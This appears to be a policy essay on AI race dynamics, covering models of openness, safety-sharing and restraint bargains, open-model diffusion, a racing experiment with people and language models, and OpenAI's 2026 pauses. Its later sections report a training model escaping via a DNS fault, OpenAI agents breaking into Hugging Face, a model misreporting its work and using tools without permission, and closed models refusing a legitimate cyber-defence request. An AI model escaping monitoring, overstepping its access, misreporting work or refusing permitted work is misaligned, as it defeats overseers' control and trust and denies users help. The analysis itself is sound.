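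Emery-Xu and colleagues also expect m to rise as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 American scientists could forecast fairly accurately when they would have a bomb, and the government kept their work secret. When Emery-Xu and colleagues wrote, many experts thought human-level AI was decades away, which favoured openness. Expected timelines are now much shorter. A government that thinks the race is nearly over may also think a small lead will decide it, and by this reasoning it would be safer for close rivals not to know how close they are.

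Anthropic has nevertheless started to publish such information. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the company announced that its model Claude was leading 26% of its AI research and development and taking part in more than 90% of it. Anthropic also disclosed that safety work had received 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one week of July. In November, METR reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying the company had removed details of what caused the speed-up because they risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

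If a developer reports that automated research has sped up its work but leaves out the details, rivals can't copy the methods, but they still learn that such a speed-up is possible. A rival that was unsure whether automated research would work now has better reason to invest in it. But regulators and the public can respond to the speed-up only if they know about it.

Both models also leave out the best reason for openness, which is that rivals usually need some of it to keep an agreement, because the teams in them choose once and can't make agreements. Fudenberg and Koh's firms could pace themselves only because each soon noticed when the other sped up. But openness can make a race more dangerous when there is no agreement, so it would be risky for Washington and Beijing to exchange detailed progress reports for years before agreeing on any limits.

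### Sharing safety methods

A state can share safety methods without revealing how capable its AI systems are, so sharing them looks less risky. But the models by Roussel and colleagues and by Gan suggested that safer methods may tempt racers to go faster. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) ask when this temptation outweighs the benefit. In their model, a state can use a powerful version of a new technology that it doesn't fully understand, use a weaker but safer version, or wait until it knows more.

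Suppose the powerful version has a 20% chance of causing a disaster and the weaker one 2%, and a state chooses the weaker one. A rival then shares research that reduces the danger of the powerful version to 8%. If the state decides that this is acceptable and switches, the risk rises from 2% to 8%. If the research had instead reduced the danger to 1%, switching would have lowered the risk from 2% to 1%. And if the state had been using the powerful version all along, even the first improvement would have cut the risk from 20% to 8%.

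Oddly, this makes sharing safety methods more likely to help between bitter enemies than between mild rivals. Bitter enemies are more likely to be using the riskiest version already, so safety methods can't lead them to choose a riskier one. AI companies still hold some things back. Anthropic, for instance, postponed a training run to improve security and alignment. A partial fix that made such a run look safe enough to go ahead could do more harm than good, but a reliable fix would reduce the risk even if every company then went ahead.

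Sharing a safety method also doesn't make anyone use it. The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, and it refused none of the tasks involving cyberattacks or potentially dangerous biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Companies can learn from published research how to train a model to refuse such requests, but they need a reason to do it. Users can also remove safeguards from a model they run on their own computers.

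Some safety knowledge also helps attackers. When programmers publish a fix for a security hole, they also show where the hole was. A report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, turned fixes to the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Publishing fixes was much safer when an expert needed several weeks to turn one into an attack.

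Some safety research is still worth sharing. For example, tests that show whether a model is deceiving its developers would be useful to any government that feared losing control of its AI, and would give a rival little it could use in an attack. Washington and Beijing could start by sharing research of that kind.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

Sharing capabilities helps a rival catch up, so it looks like the most reckless of the three. But Stafford and Trager (2022) argue in *The IAEA Solution* that a leader can share its discoveries in exchange for restraint. They named the idea after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they aren't making weapons.

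In the model, two states, a leader and a follower, decide each period whether to do research. Research may produce an ordinary advance, which brings economic and military benefits, but it may also cause an accident that harms both. Any advance could turn out to be the one that produces transformative AI, which ends the race and gives the winner a large, lasting advantage.

Under the bargain, the follower stops its own research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one with the follower, so the gap stays the same. If the leader fails to share or the follower resumes its research, both race from then on. The leader gains because it is certain to reach transformative AI first. The follower gets a steady supply of technology without paying for the research. Both states face less risk of accidents, because only the leader tries out new systems and it shares only what it has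 already tested.

If the leader paid the follower in cash instead of sharing technology, the leader would keep advancing while the follower stood still, so the follower's threat to resume the race would keep weakening. Suppose the follower would give up any race once it was five discoveries behind. When the gap reaches five, the leader can safely stop paying. The follower foresees this and plans to resume racing at a gap of four. The leader foresees that and plans to stop paying at three, and so on until neither wants to start the arrangement. A single large payment doesn't work either, because the follower could take the money and carry on racing. Sharing technology avoids the problem by keeping the follower close enough that it could still credibly resume the race.

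Cash can still work when discoveries are rare, because the payments then last long enough to be worth having. Stafford and Trager find some cases in which only cash works. Sharing works better when ordinary advances come quickly but transformative AI is a long way off.

### Neither too close nor too far behind

Whether both states accept the bargain depends on the size of the gap between them. A follower close behind has a good chance of winning, so it would rather race than accept second place. If the gap is large, the leader will probably win anyway and would rather keep its discoveries to itself. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the follower refuses the bargain if it is one discovery behind, both states accept it at a gap of two, and the leader refuses at three or more.

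Higher stakes can make the bargain easier. In the same example, if the follower's loss when a rival wins is cut from 4 to 1, no gap is acceptable to both sides. The follower would accept second place however far behind it was, but the leader would no longer fear a race enough to share anything.

The bargain also depends on how valuable ordinary advances are. If they bring little benefit, a follower that is far enough behind gives up, so the leader doesn't need to offer it anything. If they are extremely valuable, the follower wants to do its own research however far behind, and the leader wants to keep its discoveries to itself, so they can't reach a bargain, whatever the gap between them. This is a serious problem for AI, because companies and armies expect large benefits from each new model well before anyone builds AGI.

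The two states may not need to monitor each other perfectly for the bargain to hold. Stafford and Trager tried one version of the model in which the follower can do research secretly and another in which the leader can hide its discoveries. In both versions, the bargain still holds in some cases. A follower has little reason to cheat if transformative AI is many periods away, since secret research is expensive and an accident could expose it. A leader that can hide its discoveries can promise to share one at fixed intervals, so the follower notices if one doesn't arrive.

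These results are less encouraging if transformative AI is near. In the example where a gap of two works, the leader has a 40% chance of a discovery in each period, and each discovery has a 10% chance of producing transformative AI. The bargain would therefore last 25 periods on average. If it were likely to last only two or three, the follower would receive very little before losing the race, and would have more reason to try to win it.

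The bargain also doesn't make the leader slow down, though removing a rival gives the leader more time to be careful. To accept it, China would have to give up its most ambitious AI research and trust America to build the most powerful system in history alone. Salib and Goldstein think China would reject any deal that left it permanently in second place. China might consider a narrower bargain, such as receiving tested medical and industrial AI in return for staying out of one especially dangerous line of research.

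### How well the nuclear treaty fits

Stafford and Trager's main precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. In 1963 President Kennedy had warned that the number of nuclear-armed states might increase enormously within a decade. The treaty promised countries without the bomb the "fullest possible exchange" of civilian nuclear technology if they agreed not to acquire weapons. Today about 40 countries can build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

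The negotiations fit the argument about the gap fairly well. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a treaty that only banned the spread of weapons. Other countries objected that this would permanently divide the world into nuclear haves and have-nots. They had bargaining power because American intelligence had judged in 1958 that several of them could build a bomb within ten years. The two superpowers then added the promises about civilian technology. The countries that objected were close enough to building a bomb to worry the superpowers, but most were far enough behind to want help with nuclear power.

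Historians disagree about how important that trade was. Dane Swango argues that when the United States ratified the treaty, it wasn't committed to helping countries that gave up weapons, and that it also shared technology with some countries that never joined. Many countries had another reason to go without a bomb, because a nuclear-armed ally had promised to defend them. Civilian nuclear help may even have spread the bomb. Some studies find that countries that received it were more likely to seek weapons, although one of them also finds that joining the treaty made a country less likely to start a weapons programme.

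The treaty is a poor guide to relations between the United States and China, because it was a deal between the strongest powers and weaker ones. The superpowers didn't offer each other civilian technology in return for restraint, and both kept adding long-range warheads until the late 1980s. The treaty would be a better model for a later agreement in which Washington and Beijing jointly offered AI technology to other countries that agreed not to build the most dangerous systems.

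AI is also harder than nuclear technology to divide into safe and dangerous parts. A country can run a nuclear power station for decades without making bomb material, and inspectors can measure its uranium. A leader that shared a useful AI model would probably give away part of what it wanted the follower to give up.

### Publishing without asking for anything

In Stafford and Trager's bargain, the leader shares its discoveries in exchange for the follower's restraint. This works only if the follower can't get those discoveries another way. But researchers publish papers, engineers change employers, and some companies let anyone download their models, all without obliging the recipient to hold back. Open publication therefore works against the bargain.

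A company may still have good reasons to publish. *Share to Scare* (Jansen, 2026) shows that a firm may share an efficient technology to convince a competitor that the firm is stronger than expected. The competitor becomes stronger by copying the technology, but may also become less willing to compete hard. In Jansen's model, at most one firm shares technology for this reason. Open models also help Nvidia to sell chips and bring customers to Alibaba's cloud business, according to the research firm RedMonk, cited in @IT's Japanese report *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*. China's government supports several developers of open models, partly through a fund of about $8 billion.

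Almost all of the best open-weight models are now Chinese, so the followers publish more of their best work than the leaders do. American companies can study these models as easily as anyone else. When Hugging Face suffered a cyberattack, it first tried to use leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked its requests, so it defended itself with one of Z.ai's open models.

The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka has measured how far open models lag behind closed ones. He matched each open model with the first publicly released closed model to score at least as well on a fixed capability index. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports that most open models were two to six months behind when they came out. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

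Other measures give a longer delay. Epoch AI, a research group, found in May that the best open models had been four months behind on average since January. For cyberattack skills, Epoch AI found a delay of six to seven months in October. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), had found a delay of four to seven months in the summer, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 sets of tests and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for a test they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide, and open models may be further behind than Raschka's index suggests.

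A company can also take knowledge that its rival never meant to share. In a method called distillation, it sends a leading model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. In late July, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were doing this illicitly. @IT reports that the White House also hinted at sanctions and at banning American companies from using Chinese models. Nvidia's Jensen Huang published a letter against restrictions on open models, and by the end of the week 235 companies had signed it, including Google and OpenAI.

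American developers describe distillation as a breach of their terms of service, because it is unclear whether copyright covers a model. Those terms give them little legal power over a company in Beijing. They can try to detect and block suspicious customers, but a developer that sells answers to millions of people can't easily tell which customers will train their own models on them. Selling a model more widely gives others more chances to copy it, so leaving AI to the market spreads knowledge even when every company wants to keep its own secret.

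AI progress also depends heavily on knowledge that can spread. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms have contributed most to the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, less computing power than outsiders had usually estimated. Engineers who change jobs can take better algorithms with them, but not the hardware. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to find and test those algorithms.

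Openness may now be declining for commercial reasons. @IT reports that Meta has moved from open models to a closed one, that Moonshot tightened its licence for Kimi K3, and that Alibaba restricts commercial use of its largest model. Developers also wait longer between announcing a model and letting people download it. They used to attribute these delays to safety checks, but the reasons are increasingly commercial. A company that spends billions of dollars on a model has to earn that back, and competitors can sell access to a free model for little more than the cost of running it.

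### The prize for being first

If knowledge spreads within months, being first may not be worth much. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses this point to dispute the claim that America must cut regulation to stay ahead. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, and argues that it makes no sense to give up safety permanently for a lead that soon disappears. In the RAND model, racing is worth less when the loser can soon catch up, which partly supports his argument.

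Companies still earn a great deal from a short lead. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a report by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most used models in August on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose between hundreds of models, were open. But closed models accounted for 96% of spending there between May and September 2025. The spending figure is a year older, so open models may have a larger share now. Even so, customers seem willing to pay much more for the best model than for one a few months older. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, explains that closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, so open ones never quite catch up.

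Fast copying can therefore make companies race harder. A drug company with a 20-year patent can rest after a success, but an AI company whose lead lasts four months has to produce another advance almost at once. Fast copying could have the opposite effect on governments, because a rival whose leads are always short is less likely to gain the lasting dominance that governments fear most.

That reassurance depends on leaders continuing to sell their best models. A leader that kept a model secret and used it to automate its research would give its rivals much less to copy.

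### Whether copying makes restraint pointless

Fast diffusion also weakens the case for restricting access to a powerful model. Anthropic's Mythos, for example, has strong cyberattack skills. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argues that open models have come so close to the leading ones that nobody can keep such skills out of the wrong hands any longer. If so, a company that restricts access gives up sales and achieves very little.

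That goes too far, because a delay of several months helps defenders. Suppose software companies need five months to fix the security holes that a new model can find. If only they have access to the model and open models are six months behind, they finish in time. If the delay falls to three months, attackers have two months to exploit the remaining holes. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's warning that a shorter delay leaves defenders less time to prepare. Restricting access becomes less useful as the delay shrinks, but it is pointless only if defenders don't use the time.

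Restraint in building AI weakens for a different reason, which is that a careful leader can't make its rival's system safe. In the basic version of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, only the winner's system can cause a disaster, so a careful leader protects everyone. When the loser's system can cause one too, they find that both states invest less in safety. If the leader raises its safety level from 0.5 to 0.9, overall safety rises by 0.4 when only its own system counts, but by 0.2 when the follower's counts equally, so the leader gives up just as much speed for half the benefit.

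Diffusion reduces the fear that a rival will gain lasting dominance, but it also gives dangerous AI to more people whom a careful leader can't control. Which effect matters more depends on the danger. Fast diffusion should reassure a government that mainly fears conquest by a rival, but it should alarm one that mainly fears criminals will use AI to attack its hospitals, since its own restraint will do little to protect it.

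How much a pause achieves also depends on whether the follower can advance without the leader. Suppose the leader halts for six months and the follower is four months behind. A follower that can only copy the leader can catch up, but then has nothing left to copy. One that can do its own research at the leader's old pace will be two months ahead when the halt ends.

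## How competitors behave when a rival pulls ahead or holds back

The follower in these examples always takes advantage of a pause, because each side in the models works out its best move and makes it. Real competitors might instead copy a rival's caution, or take more risks once they fall behind. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested this by pairing paid volunteers online and asking each to run a company in a technology race.

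### A race between volunteers

The rules were as follows:

- In each round, both players choose Safe, which moves them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moves them 1.5 steps. They choose at the same time and then see each other's choice, progress and risk.
- Each round pays a few points. Both players get 1 if both choose Safe and 2 if both choose Unsafe. If they differ, the Unsafe player gets 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.
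- The race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so nobody knows which round will be the last.
- Whoever has gone further wins 100 points, worth £2. If the players tie, they split the prize.
- A player who wins or ties may then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this is the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

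In a race of nine rounds, the average under these rules, two players who always choose Safe each get 9 points from the rounds and 50 from the prize, or 59 in total. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins by half a step and gets 110.4 points, with a setback risk of only a ninth of the maximum. Allowing for that risk, the player averages about 103 points when the maximum is 60%, and 99 when it is 90%. So a player can gain a lot by being slightly less careful than the other, and the maximum risk makes little difference to that gain. But if both choose Unsafe throughout, each averages only 27 points at a maximum of 60%, less than half of what each would get if both stayed safe.

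Neither of Fernández Domingos and Han's main preregistered predictions held. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but from the second round on, players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both levels. They also expected people's attitudes to risk to predict their choices. Before the race, each player picked one of six gambles, ranging from a sure payment to a bet on 2 or 70 points, but that choice did not predict how safely they played.

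Fernández Domingos and Han added the group with a maximum risk of 10% after seeing these results. Its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time, and the difference from the other groups is statistically significant in a simple comparison. But 69% of them came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the group with a maximum risk of 60%. The difference in choices is no longer significant in a regression that controls for nationality, other personal traits and the influence paired players have on each other.

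### Copying a rival and falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 people and found that the best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's last move. In their fullest analysis, a player who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. For a player who would otherwise have a 50% chance of switching, that raises the chance to about 65%.

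The evidence about falling behind is much weaker. In the same analysis, each step of lead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, with a p-value of 0.048, just below the usual cutoff of 0.05. When Fernández Domingos and Han left out each player's first-round choice, the p-value rose to 0.113. Both estimates apply only to rounds after both players had chosen Safe. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the analysis instead estimated more Unsafe play by those who were ahead. A simpler analysis, which assumes race position has the same effect in all situations, also links being ahead with slightly more Unsafe play, though not significantly.

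The paper's title therefore goes well beyond its results. "Drives" implies a cause, but Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their estimates show associations, because a player's position depends on both players' earlier moves. No group played without a competitor, so they also can't show that competition made anyone less careful. A title about copying the rival would have fitted the data better, though even that finding is not completely secure. In the regression they had planned in advance, the rival's last move falls just short of significance (p = 0.057). The best predictor in that regression is the player's own last move, and people who had just chosen Unsafe were less likely to choose it again.

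The rules also give a trailing player an unusually strong reason to take risks. Only a player who wins or ties can suffer a setback, so choosing Unsafe puts a trailing player at risk only if they catch up. A real developer, by contrast, can cause an accident even while behind.

If competitors do tend to copy each other, they will hold back when a rival does, as a trust dilemma requires. But they will also copy a rival's first careless move, which could worsen a race already under way. The experiment can't show how people would behave if a mistake harmed everyone, because a setback harmed only the player who suffered it, who lost a few pounds.

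### The same race between language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, reran the race with AI language models as players. Seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each played 30 races against copies of themselves. Pham and colleagues compared the first five rounds with those of the human volunteers, then worked out which facts about the race best predicted an Unsafe choice.

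| Player | Unsafe choices | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap in progress |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None stands out |
| People | 56% | Rival's last move |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% | Maximum risk for two, rival's last move for one |

GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe almost as often as people did but, judging by its moves, for different reasons. The rival's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people's choices and only 7% for the model's. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe nearly every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%.

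The volunteers also played in far more varied ways than Claude Opus 5. When Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play, the volunteers' races covered all eleven and Claude's only two. A theoretical model in which successful strategies spread through a population matched the volunteers no better than Claude did. At its standard settings, it predicts Unsafe play 99%, 98% and 2% of the time as the maximum risk rises, compared with 64%, 56% and 56% for the volunteers. Models of AI races, including several of those above, often have sharp thresholds at which everyone changes course, but the people in this experiment didn't behave that way.

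Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five players, but only with the two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time in groups of three, 27% in groups of four and 22% in groups of five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. These figures don't isolate the effect of having more rivals, because the payoffs changed too. If everyone chooses Safe, each player gains a third of a point per round in a group of three, breaks even in a group of four and loses a fifth of a point in a group of five.

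In these larger races, GPT-5-nano's choices seemed to support the idea that falling behind makes players reckless. It chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. But when the prompt described the company's boss as a keen risk-taker, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal arises mainly because Unsafe moves are faster, which puts players who make many of them in front, rather than because of how leaders think. The same problem affects the human data, where winners had chosen Unsafe more often than losers.

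Rewording the prompt to make the boss very bold instead of very cautious raised Unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points in the models that Pham and colleagues tested this way. It is unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested understanding in detail on another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time.

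Sarah Kreps hoped that governments could use AI to forecast how a rival would react in a crisis. Stronger models may forecast better, but two governments could get opposite forecasts from the same facts if they used different models or described the rival's leader differently.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

AI companies have written a form of copying into their own safety policies. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tests its models for dangerous capabilities against two thresholds, High and Critical. It promises not to release a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. If a model reaches Critical, it promises to sufficiently minimize the risks during development too, even if it never plans to release the model. OpenAI makes both promises whether or not its rivals do the same.

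But when OpenAI updated the framework in April 2025, it added an exception saying it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly disclose the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that the exception drew criticism.

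The third condition is less strict than it looks. In the RAND model, the full harm is done as soon as one rival accelerates, so a company could almost always conclude that relaxing its own safeguards made little difference. The condition would be much harder to meet in Gan's model, where each lab adds its own danger. The public-notice condition does more to limit abuse, because outsiders would at least know when OpenAI had used the exception.

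The exception also covers only a rival's releases. OpenAI could not use it merely on the suspicion that a competitor was secretly training something dangerous, the kind of suspicion that drives a security dilemma.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also found capability thresholds in the policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and according to Brundage, both companies had similar exceptions in 2025. If each company may lower its standard to match a careless rival, one careless company could lead the others to lower theirs in turn, though OpenAI's fourth condition is meant to keep standards from falling all the way.

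Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for research has a fixed length, so outsiders can check it by counting the days. OpenAI's framework instead sets a safety standard and lets OpenAI decide when it has met that standard. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

OpenAI has changed its promises several times. It published its safety framework in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. In May 2026 it added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models under the European Union's AI Act, and kept the older one for practices that go beyond what the law requires. In August 2026 it announced that it would revise the older document again to cover more of the risks that arise during training.

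So far in 2026, OpenAI has mostly tightened its safeguards, even though Z.ai's weakly safeguarded open models have arguably given it grounds to relax them. OpenAI didn't invoke the exception in its August announcements about its own dangerous capabilities. This is some evidence against the idea that companies lower their standards to match their least careful competitor. However, OpenAI had another reason to tighten its safeguards, because its own agents had just broken into Hugging Face.

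### What OpenAI held back in 2026

The break-in led to several pauses. The second began after tests of Astra, a model then in development, showed a jump in hacking skill. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out Astra reaching the Critical threshold. A model reaches this threshold if, for example, it can, without human help, find unknown security holes in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them.

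| When | What OpenAI stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| July | Running its leading models on research tasks that could execute code or reach the internet | Until it had secured each task |
| 7 August | Internal work with Astra that fell short of new security rules | Until the work met the rules |
| Announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards good results, on models meant for release | Two weeks |
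| Announced 18 August | Its largest planned run of this training | No end date given |
| After 20 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
| 28 September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled |

The halt after 20 September followed another escape. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a research model in training exploited a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses and got limited internet access, which it used to query a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring caught it within 15 minutes.

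Some of these steps were expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used to run the models being watched, and describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security work. Customers never saw most of the models involved, so they couldn't have rewarded OpenAI for its care. These pauses are therefore better evidence of restraint than a delay to a faulty product would be. But each followed an alarming event inside the company, so they are weak evidence about whether a company would stop because of a danger that hadn't yet become apparent.

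The Critical threshold didn't keep Astra off the market for long. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, within weeks of the August warning.

### The release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where it often launches new products.

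Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* gives the fullest account, based on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help, but worse in two ways. It was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and stopping it from giving up too easily. The persistence customers pay for can also lead a model to ignore limits.

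OpenAI cancelled one model but didn't stop competing. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*, called this pace "breakneck speed". At the conference, OpenAI still launched GPT-6.1 Sol, the cheaper counterpart of the cancelled model, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*.

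OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, so its customers waited about two to seven weeks longer for a better top model.

Seven weeks after withholding a model because it was unreliable, OpenAI sold one that was in some ways more dangerous and was rated as more capable in areas that worry governments. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that the new model reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks and was the first OpenAI had released to the public with a High rating for speeding up AI development. OpenAI responded with more monitoring and stricter filters.

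### What rivals did meanwhile, and what the delay cost

Anthropic and Google didn't hold back their own releases in the meantime. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which beat GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests. Google released Gemini 4 Carbon, which cost less to use than GPT-6 Astra and beat it on a broad index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) gives the scores on the index's current version.

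| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 |
| GPT-6 Astra | About 57 |

Just before 17 November, OpenAI's best public model was 3 points behind Google's and 8 behind Anthropic's. Its next release put it back ahead of Google. Elon Musk's company had also released Grok 4.7 shortly before, according to CoinGape's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Major AI Performance Upgrades*.

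Anthropic and Google would probably have released their models on much the same dates even if GPT-6.1 Astra had come out, because companies plan major models months ahead. These launches therefore don't show rivals taking advantage of OpenAI's restraint. OpenAI's example also didn't visibly persuade either company to cancel anything, though Anthropic postponed a training run in November for its own reasons. Seven weeks is too short to see whether rivals would exploit OpenAI's restraint or follow it.

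The commercial cost is also hard to measure. OpenAI lost the chance to show developers a new top model at its own conference and spent some weeks selling an older one against stronger competition. If its revenue grew more slowly that autumn, the cancellation would be only one possible reason. Google was charging less, Anthropic had a higher-scoring model, and OpenAI's own cheaper models may have drawn customers away from its expensive ones. OpenAI also cut Astra's price by 20% in November, which would reduce revenue unless customers used it more.

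OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after GPT-6.2 Astra came out, cites the cancelled model as proof that the company is pacing itself, and acknowledges that its stricter requirements slow down its releases. A critic could point out that OpenAI held back in September, when it had just released a leading model, and launched again in November, once it had fallen behind. That timing would fit the claim that competitors become less careful when they trail, but it would fit equally well if OpenAI's researchers had needed seven weeks to fix the faults. Comparing the two models' results on the same tests of honesty and permission would help to show which explanation is right.

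OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra best supports the view that market forces restrain companies. Businesses don't want AI agents to misreport the work they have done, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold the model back as well as an ethical one. It had much less commercial reason to worry about harm to people who would never use the model. Companies are also more likely to publicise a cancelled launch than a test they loosened to meet a deadline, so the public cases probably make the industry look more careful than it is.

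A delay of weeks is also a poor guide to a pause of a year. OpenAI's customers still had GPT-6 Astra, its researchers could keep working on a replacement, and everyone involved expected the delay to end soon. A company that stopped training for a year would have an ageing product, and its investors and staff would have to decide whether to wait for it to resume.

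## How long restraint can last before a rival overtakes

A developer that stops for a year gives its rivals a year to catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how long a leading country could pause before a follower overtook it, and how long two countries could keep an agreement to pause. As in Gan's paper on competing labs, the months and percentages are illustrations, not forecasts, and some are based on the AI Futures Project's scenario.

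### Why a six-month lead can last a year

In Gan's model, the follower's own research moves it forward by a fixed amount, a, each month. The follower also learns from the leader, and this diffusion closes a fraction δ of the gap each month. If the gap is G, the follower advances by a + δG per month.

When the leader halts, the gap shrinks and the follower has less and less to copy. From an initial gap of G₀, the gap after t months is

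G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ.

The follower catches up when this reaches zero, which happens when e^(δt) equals 1 + δG₀/a. Taking logarithms gives the catch-up time,

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ,

where u is δG₀/a, the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader halts.

Suppose the gap is 100 units, the follower's own research covers 3.4 units a month and diffusion closes 13.3% of the remaining gap each month. The follower starts out covering 16.7 units a month, so at that speed it is six months behind. But after six months, 31 units remain and it is covering only 7.5 a month. Here u is 3.9, and the catch-up time is ln(4.9) / 0.133, or 12 months. A follower covering 16.7 units a month through its own research alone would catch up in six months.

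The 12-month figure is the AI Futures Project's judgement, and Gan worked backwards from it to calculate how much of the follower's initial progress must come from copying the leader's discoveries. The share is 94% with a four-month lead, about 80% with a six-month lead and 58% with an eight-month lead. Nobody has measured the real share for China. If Chinese companies depend less on American discoveries than Gan calculated, an American pause could not last as long.

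A leader that slows down can stay ahead longer than one that stops. The follower eventually overtakes only if the leader's speed falls below a. In the example, the leader could cut its speed by almost 80%, to 3.4 units a month, and the follower would keep getting closer without passing it. But the leader would end up with almost no time to react if the follower sped up.

### What a pause does to the danger

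In the full version of the model, computing power doubles every six months, better AI speeds up research, and a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at each later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been.

If both countries race, the chance of a catastrophe is 80%. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and moves its research computing to safety work, the chance falls to 29%. If both pause for 12 months, it falls to 27%. Pausing alone uses up the leader's whole lead, but the leader still finishes first because its own research is more than seven times as fast as the follower's.

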